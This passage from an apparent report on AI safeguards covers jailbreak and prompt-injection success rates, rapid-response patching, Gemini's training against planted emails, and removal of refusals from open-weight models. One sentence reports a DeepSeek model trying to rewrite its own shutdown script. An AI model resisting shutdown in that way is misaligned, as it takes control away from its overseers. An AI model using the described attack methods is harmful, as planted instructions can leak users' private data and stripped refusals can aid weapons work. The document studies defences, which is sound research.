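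A developer who tests only with old attacks will therefore overestimate how well the patch works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive testing defeated most published defences. This mainly affects weights, prompts and classifiers, since rewording an email does nothing against the recipient check or CaMeL.

### A hundred tries

If a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who learns nothing still has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one of 100 through, and a 95 per cent chance with 300. Account bans change this sum by making failure expensive. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $b$ the chance that a blocked attempt leads to a ban. An account then gets one success before its ban with probability

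$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent and $b$ at 10 per cent, that comes to about 9 per cent. The attacker still needs 100 attempts on average, but now loses about ten accounts. The bans achieve little if new accounts are free, but they may matter more than the safeguard's accuracy if each account needs a verified identity.

An attacker who needs more answers also has to make more attempts and loses more accounts. Someone who needs 20 answers would make about 2,000 attempts and lose about 200 accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses similar reasoning for biological weapons. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help, tailored to each step. Monitoring can also reduce $p$. When an account looks risky, OpenAI can switch the model to a stricter refusal boundary, so later attempts are less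 likely to work.

A universal jailbreak undoes much of this. The attacker has to find it only once and can then use it to get all 20 answers, at least until someone notices. Bans are also a poor defence against planted emails, because the sender doesn't need an account with the company that runs the assistant. The sender can test the attack on another copy of the same product and then send one finished message.

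Real attempts aren't independent, so these sums are only a guide. Repeating a request works less often than calculated if the model nearly always resists that request, while an attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 selected attacks and counted a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts succeeded. By that measure, the attack success rate was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol.

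If all of Gray Swan's scenarios were equally hard, a success rate of 8.5 per cent over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 per cent per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed in 45 per cent of scenarios. The true figure is probably lower, because retries add little on the hardest scenarios. Even so, a developer who publishes only the single-attempt rate leaves out most of a persistent attacker's successes.

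### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is the closest direct comparison of quick patches. Fixed defences had a poor record, and people had publicly broken some of them within hours of release. The researchers therefore tested how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, rather than trying to build a system that resists every jailbreak. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six published attack strategies.

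The researchers protected three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, with a classifier that screened each request. They gave a defence one or more successful attacks from each strategy and let it adapt. Then they tested it with new attacks that used the same strategies and with variants it had never seen. They also measured how often each patched system refused ordinary requests from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

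They compared five methods, all of which also learned from extra attacks that another model had written in imitation of the observed ones.

| Method | How it works | Result after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A model writes text patterns that match known attacks but not harmless requests | Strong on the same strategies, much weaker on variants |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The input classifier gets further training on attacks and harmless requests | Best on both |
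| Embedding classifier | A simple formula sorts requests by a numerical summary of their text | Much weaker on variants |
| Classifier with examples | The software shows the classifier the five known attacks most like each new request | Lost less of its effect on variants |
| Defence prompt | A model writes a reminder of the target model's principles, which software adds to the request | Sometimes better on variants than on the same strategies |

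After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut attack success by 99.6 per cent on the same strategies and 93.6 per cent on the variants. The share of the original success rate that remained was therefore about sixteen times larger for the variants. Pattern rules cut attack success more than fifteenfold on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect when the attack changed.

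All five methods increased refusals of ordinary requests. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier, because the researchers adjusted its threshold after training to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They warn that this result may come partly from training the classifier on the same collection of conversations they used to measure refusals.

Much of the classifier's success comes from training on imitation attacks. For each strategy, a language model summarised how an observed jailbreak worked and wrote up to 1,000 similar ones aimed at other harmful requests. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average when the classifier was fine-tuned without these imitations, and about 1.3 per cent of the time when it was fine-tuned with all 1,000. A single example repeated many times gives the classifier little basis for separating the strategy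 from that request's topic and wording, whereas a thousand examples on different topics have mainly the strategy in common.

The other methods gained less from this extra data. Attack success rates roughly halved against the pattern rules and the embedding classifier. The defence prompt did better than the fine-tuned classifier when neither had any imitation attacks, but it barely improved as more were added. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped the fine-tuned classifier, but not consistently, and the number of imitations mattered more.

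All of these patches are outside the main model's weights, and none of them limits what a tool can do. The benchmark therefore shows which of these quick patches works best, but it can't show whether retraining the main model would have worked better.

The variants are also an easier test than a real attacker would be, because the researchers chose them in advance instead of searching for weaknesses in the patched classifier. The original classifier completely stopped one attack strategy, but the attack got through after the researchers adapted it to that classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about a particular rapid-response system may design new strategies to exploit it.

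They name other conditions for real-world success. Someone must notice the jailbreak before malicious users have done much with it, and the developer must be able to update the system quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found few working channels for reports, which makes the first condition hard to meet. A single failure must also be tolerable, which may be true of a slow weapons project but isn't true of the email assistant.

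### Retraining every week

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether continual retraining can keep up with attacks as they change over months, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

They then had the detector label each new request as harmful or harmless, and retrained it every week on those labels as if they were correct. At a setting that blocked one harmless request in 1,000, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 to 0.3 per cent without any new human labels. It worked as well as weekly retraining on requests labelled entirely by people.

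This is encouraging evidence for fast patching because it suggests that much of the work can run automatically. But the method works only when attacks change gradually. If the detector labels a new kind of jailbreak harmless, the next version will learn that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second check that tests whether a suspected jailbreak also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. This check missed more attacks overall (4.1 per cent) and blocked more harmless requests, but it caught some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed.

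The study used jailbreaks that people had written and shared online in 2023, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. The weekly schedule therefore kept up with attackers' changing habits, which is easier than keeping up with attackers who adapt to the detector.

*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) applies the same idea to the weights. When a detector flags a jailbreak, the software stores it with a refusal, and the developer fine-tunes the main model on the growing collection. The training also includes ordinary questions and answers to keep the model from becoming too cautious. The method still depends on the detector detecting the attack, and someone has to check the new weights for regressions after every update.

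### Gemini before and after attackers adapted

The best public test of a trained fix under adaptive attack comes from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which studies almost the same problem as the email assistant's in Google's Gemini models. Early in a conversation, the model received a private detail, such as a passport number. The user later asked for a summary of an email or calendar event that contained a planted instruction. The attack succeeded only if the model used a tool call to send the detail to the attacker.

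Three automated methods searched for planted text that would work across many conversations. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of them succeeded in more than 70 per cent of test cases in every setting, and a highly successful attack could cost less than $10 to make.

The researchers first tested eight defences outside the weights, including warnings in the prompt, rewording the incoming text, and several kinds of classifier. They attacked each defence with text prepared against the undefended model, and then with text prepared against the defence itself. The adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. In the other eight, the original attack worked better, so the researchers suspect that the defence only gave the search for adapted text poor feedback.

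Google trained the Gemini 2.5 model itself to resist planted instructions. Shi and colleagues collected thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a response that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. To test whether the resistance would extend to a tool not covered in training, they left the calendar tool out of the training data.

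| Attacks | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks, reused | 92% | 18% |
| Strongest new attack, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Strongest new attack, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |

The fix looked excellent when Shi and colleagues tested it with old attacks, which they had prepared against Gemini 2.0. When they prepared new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the strongest one still worked about half the time on email and nearly always on the calendar. They say that without the adaptive tests they would have wrongly concluded that the model was more robust than it is.

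The training lowered the average success rate of adapted attacks, across all three search methods and both tools, from 89 to 42 per cent, and one method stopped working on the calendar altogether. The model also kept its general abilities, contrary to a common worry about adversarial training. But the strongest search needed fewer queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5 (2,160 for each tool) than on Gemini 2.0 (2,700 for email and 4,320 for the calendar).

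A one-line warning not to reveal the user's private information, which software placed after the untrusted text, worked better than the training. With the warning, the strongest calendar attack succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5. This supports using both the training and the warning, but most of the protection seems to have come from the warning. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with people they trust. Shi and colleagues think that the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one tool call, and may work less well against longer attacks.

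Newer models may have learned more from this kind of training. OpenAI strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, then concentrated on the model itself for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For severe biological requests, the figures were 98.2 per cent and 10.3 per cent. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking earlier GPT models. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, and Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that could adjust to its answers.

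OpenAI found no material loss of protection when it reran old jailbreaks on Astra with safeguards in place. It also searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got the model to help with exploits, which it patched before continuing the search.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes

The time experts need to break a system is a more useful measure of progress than a success rate on a fixed test, because it includes the time spent adapting the attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. On the later system they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new attack.

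The UK AI Security Institute attributes such gains to extra layers of safeguards, safety training, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. Rapid patching may therefore explain part of the gains, but this comparison doesn't show how much. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then, and the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as models without safeguards.

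The gains are also narrow. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In one public competition, more capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. How much a developer invests in defence seems to matter more.

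Results from 2026 are mixed. The institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several updates, but a configuration problem kept the testers from checking the final version, The Decoder reports. The institute's testers had only partial success against Fable 5 after more than two days. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for the later Fable 5.1.

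In July 2026, FAR.AI began publishing the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. An attacker who needs only one capable model can choose the one that is cheapest to jailbreak, so if one company patches quickly, the attacker may switch to a competitor's model.

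A model can be hard to jailbreak universally but still easy to jailbreak for some particular requests. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an automated attacker that revised each attempt in response to the model's answers, with no human expert involved. Its strongest method got harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5 per cent of requests and from Fable 5 on 6.1 per cent, typically after one or two revisions.

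Automation could also make the expert hours spent on past attacks a poor guide to the difficulty of future ones. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Defenders use automation too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Few companies could pay for a search of that size before every release.

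### Patch speed against search time

The case for rapid patching depends on whether it raises attackers' costs faster than they can find variants. Suppose attackers need $F$ days on average to find a new jailbreak after each patch, and the developer needs $T$ days to notice it and fix it. If this cycle repeats, a working jailbreak exists for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{T}{T+F}$$

With $F$ at 2 days and $T$ at 18, the figure is 90 per cent. Cutting $T$ to one day reduces it to 33 per cent. If the patches also generalise well enough that attackers need 20 days to find each new jailbreak, it falls to about 5 per cent. But ten groups searching independently, each taking 20 days on average, would together find a jailbreak about every two days. $T$ also has no limit if nobody notices the jailbreak.

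RapidResponseBench suggests that developers can quickly make a patch that covers many variants. There is much less evidence that $F$ rises over repeated rounds. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that UK testers produced universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI patched the specific attacks they reported. Unless each round took the testers noticeably longer than the last, the patches removed individual jailbreaks without making the next one much harder to find.

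Fixes seem to hold up better against biological weapons misuse, because breaking the best-defended systems now takes hours instead of minutes. They seem to hold up less well for the email assistant, because Google's retraining didn't make the strongest search take any longer and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

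## What remains when the surrounding controls can be removed

Account bans, classifiers and rapid patches depend on the developer or a cooperative customer running the model. Someone with a private copy of the weights can run the model without them. That person writes the system prompt, decides whether to use a classifier, sets the permissions in the tool harness and can retrain the model. They can also ignore any repaired version the developer publishes.

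The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as flaws appear, control access, and withdraw the model.

### Who runs the copy

An open-weight model can still have outer controls if a company hosts it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek serves its models from its own machines, where it can filter requests and install new weights. It also lets people download the models, but they don't get the filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

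Hosts still have some influence because running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, therefore expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the misuse risk from these models. But any company with enough hardware can become a host, so a user refused by one host can look for a less careful one.

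A thief who copies a closed model's weights has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same weights, so a thief who took either would have the model without any of the classifiers on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could keep patching the version its customers use, but not the stolen copy. Theft may put the weights in fewer hands than a public release would, at least until the thief shares them. But a developer that expected to keep its weights private may have relied on outer controls for dangers it would otherwise have tried to remove from the model.

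Updates to open models reach only the people who choose to install them. Suppose 10,000 firms run their own copies of the model behind the email assistant, and 8,000 install a new version that resists planted emails. The update protects those 8,000 firms. If the new version instead refuses more requests for help with weapons, the same level of adoption would do very little to prevent misuse, because anyone who wants that help will keep the old version.

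### Safeguards for willing operators

Some developers publish safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Both are free to download, and an operator can use either one to screen a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning its open gpt-oss models to judge text against a written policy.

Anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out. Tse and colleagues still recommend such add-ons because they help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers a starting point for their own safeguards.

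An optional safeguard is therefore useful or not depending on whom it protects. A company that runs an email assistant has good reason to keep a filter against planted emails, because the filter protects the company. But a filter against weapons questions protects other people from the operator, so an operator who wants to ask those questions will switch it off.

The same is true of controls trained into the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open model on CAISI's own servers, without protection from a host. None of the 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI planted in emails, calendar events and documents took control of the model. It also resisted an adaptive automated attacker for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the closed US models. A company could download GLM-5.2 for its email assistant and keep that resistance, since the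 company would not want to train it away.

GLM-5.2's controls on misuse were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models. CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals intact, so these results show only how easily someone could misuse it through prompts.

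### Refusals are cheap to remove

Qi and colleagues needed only six steps of training to undo most of the safety behaviour of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Newer open models have the same weakness. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss some additional training before OpenAI released it. This brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its scores on general tests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, about the company's Inkling models, concludes that "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" once the weights are public.

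Often there is little to remove. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied when the testers repeated the request a few times.

Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. People who want an unrestricted model can then get one without knowing how to make it, while a patch still has to reach each copy separately.

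Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, and this can weaken refusals even when the documents are harmless. The company with the email assistant might train its copy on old correspondence to improve the style of its replies, and lose some of the developer's safety training. To notice the loss, it would have to rerun its safety tests after each round of training.

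### Training against tampering

Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. The best-known attempt is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the developer simulates attackers who fine-tune the model, and then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attacks achieve less. In simplified form, the method minimises

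$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

where $A$ is a collection of simulated attacks and $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$. The first term penalises harmful ability that the attack brings back, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the loss of useful abilities.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their method, TAR, was the first to withstand the attacks they considered, both for restricting weapons knowledge and for preserving refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that two other groups later found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

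The formula suggests why the original result didn't hold up. It rewards the model for surviving attacks from $A$, but someone with the weights can choose an attack that isn't in $A$ and keep trying in private indefinitely. Google's retrained Gemini did well against old prompt injections and badly against new ones for much the same reason. But a Gemini attacker has to go through Google's servers, where the company can watch for repeated attempts.

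These defences are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis" in how researchers test resistance to tampering, because studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open models, some with special defences, using nine kinds of tampering.

The latest results are also discouraging. An attacker may need only a simple method to get past such defences, as the title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) indicates. Tse and colleagues find that "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, tends to hide that knowledge instead, and that a small amount of further training can bring it back.

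### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge during pretraining. If the model never learns something, an attacker has to teach it that knowledge rather than uncover it. The researchers tested this on facts about viruses, toxins and laboratory methods, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

The filter worked in two stages. First, software searched the pretraining text for documents containing at least two key terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

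The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For one strictly filtered model, they excluded every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. For another, they used the classifier in the last phase of training to let some flagged documents back in. They trained a third model on the unfiltered text.

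The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. They therefore dropped any question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, each model had to judge every answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that harder version. They showed no apparent loss of general ability.

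The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier methods had withstood. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful material. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged.

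Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took less than a day on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be good training material. The biology dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

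Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each question with its summary. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination worked when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

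A model connected to a search tool could find much of what its developer had filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find it too, so the model would add little. That reply is less convincing for a model that can organise what it finds. In 2026, GAO's testers obtained plans for an attack from chatbots that had assembled existing information in hours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026) still describes tamper-resistant protection against such tool use as an unsolved problem.

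The same failure could be useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dangerous facts out of the weights and keep them in a database available only in trusted users' sessions. The provider could then change who has access without retraining the model.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on any particular document. If so, filtering can't stop the email assistant from obeying a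 stranger, because following instructions is a tendency, and it's why the company bought the model.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data on a topic probably leaves most of the facts somewhere in what remains, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove every document on their target topic.

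Later work has sought more selective ways to withhold knowledge. Tse and colleagues describe a way to train chosen abilities into separate modules during pretraining, so the developer can remove those modules before release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Other groups are working on encrypting parts of a model so that it runs only with an authorised key, but nobody has demonstrated that on a frontier model either. Thinking Machines considers filtering promising but says a capable model might work out what its developer left out.

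Even a good pretraining data filter is almost impossible to patch. If a developer discovers after release that the keyword list missed an important topic, the developer has to pretrain a new model, and the old one remains in circulation.

### Deciding on a release that nobody can recall

A developer that can't repair a model after release has to consider beforehand what attackers could turn it into. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI's rules require strong safeguards. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

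Let $C$ be a measure of dangerous ability and $M$ the set of changes that an attacker could afford to make. The relevant quantity is the ability of the worst version,

$$C^*(\theta) = \max_{m \in M} C(m(\theta))$$

If $H$ is the High threshold, $B$ is the ability of the best open model already available and $\delta$ is the largest increase the developer will accept, the two tests are roughly

$$C^*(\theta) < H \qquad \text{and} \qquad C^*(\theta) - B \le \delta$$

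Wallace and colleagues estimated $C^*$ by acting as a skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to remove the model's refusals, then trained one version in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On average, it did about as well as o3 on a separate set of tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. Because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold, it concluded that gpt-oss was too.

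Training the model in hacking achieved little, because the original had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

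In the second test, at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology evaluations. The researchers gave the competing models no extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated $C^*$, because a search for the worst version can only find a lower bound. They used fairly little training data and simple tools, and a real attacker has years to do better.

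This was a much more demanding check than most open models received at the time. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing their models with the safeguards removed. Some have since started, including Thinking Machines, which trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open models on weapons and hacking tasks.

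DeepSeek adopted a policy along these lines on 3 December 2026. It approves hosted service and open release separately, and tests every model intended for open release without the filters on its servers. For each of four kinds of risk, ChinaTechNews reports, the policy sorts models into three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for open release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
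| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | The same approval, and proof of a safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether AI companies will keep their voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

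Comparing a new model with existing ones has its own weakness, because $B$ rises with every release. Suppose the dangerous level is 100, the best open model scores 70, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 5 points. Six acceptable releases would reach 100. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. DeepSeek's top two tiers include such a check, but a model in L1 needs only the standard procedures. If a competitor had already released a dangerous model, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one without the red-line analysis. That release might add little harm beyond what the competitor's model had already caused.

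Developers can also delay publishing the weights, which can't be undone. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in a controlled setting, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning as another intermediate stage, in which customers can adapt a model while the company monitors them and can revoke access. While the model is still hosted, the developer can fix problems it learns about from early users and include the fixes in the weights it publishes.

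That works only if the hosted stage lasts long enough. Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. Four days would have been very little time to retrain the model and test the result.

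### What outsiders can do with the weights

According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. That risk depends partly on what attackers can already get. AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A closed developer's patches therefore keep a given level of ability behind safeguards for only a limited time. AISI treats the gap as a chance for defenders to prepare, but it doesn't assume that open models will match the latest jumps in closed models as quickly.

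Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate its July 2026 break-in because the guardrails of hosted models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to an explanation that Willison quotes. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so its staff could decide which safeguards applied.

Researchers also need access to the weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers had to study open models directly to learn how shallow refusal training is, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama. The discovery also led to a partial repair, which other developers could test and copy. Developers of closed models can do such research themselves, but outsiders usually cannot check the results.

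An open model can also be easier for its user to fix. The firm with the email assistant can train its own copy on planted emails as soon as it discovers the flaw, without waiting for the developer to retrain the weights, and no vendor can change or retire the model in the meantime. But the firm needs people who know how to do this, and it has to check for regressions itself. Other firms using the same model will keep the flaw until they do the same work or install someone else's repaired version.
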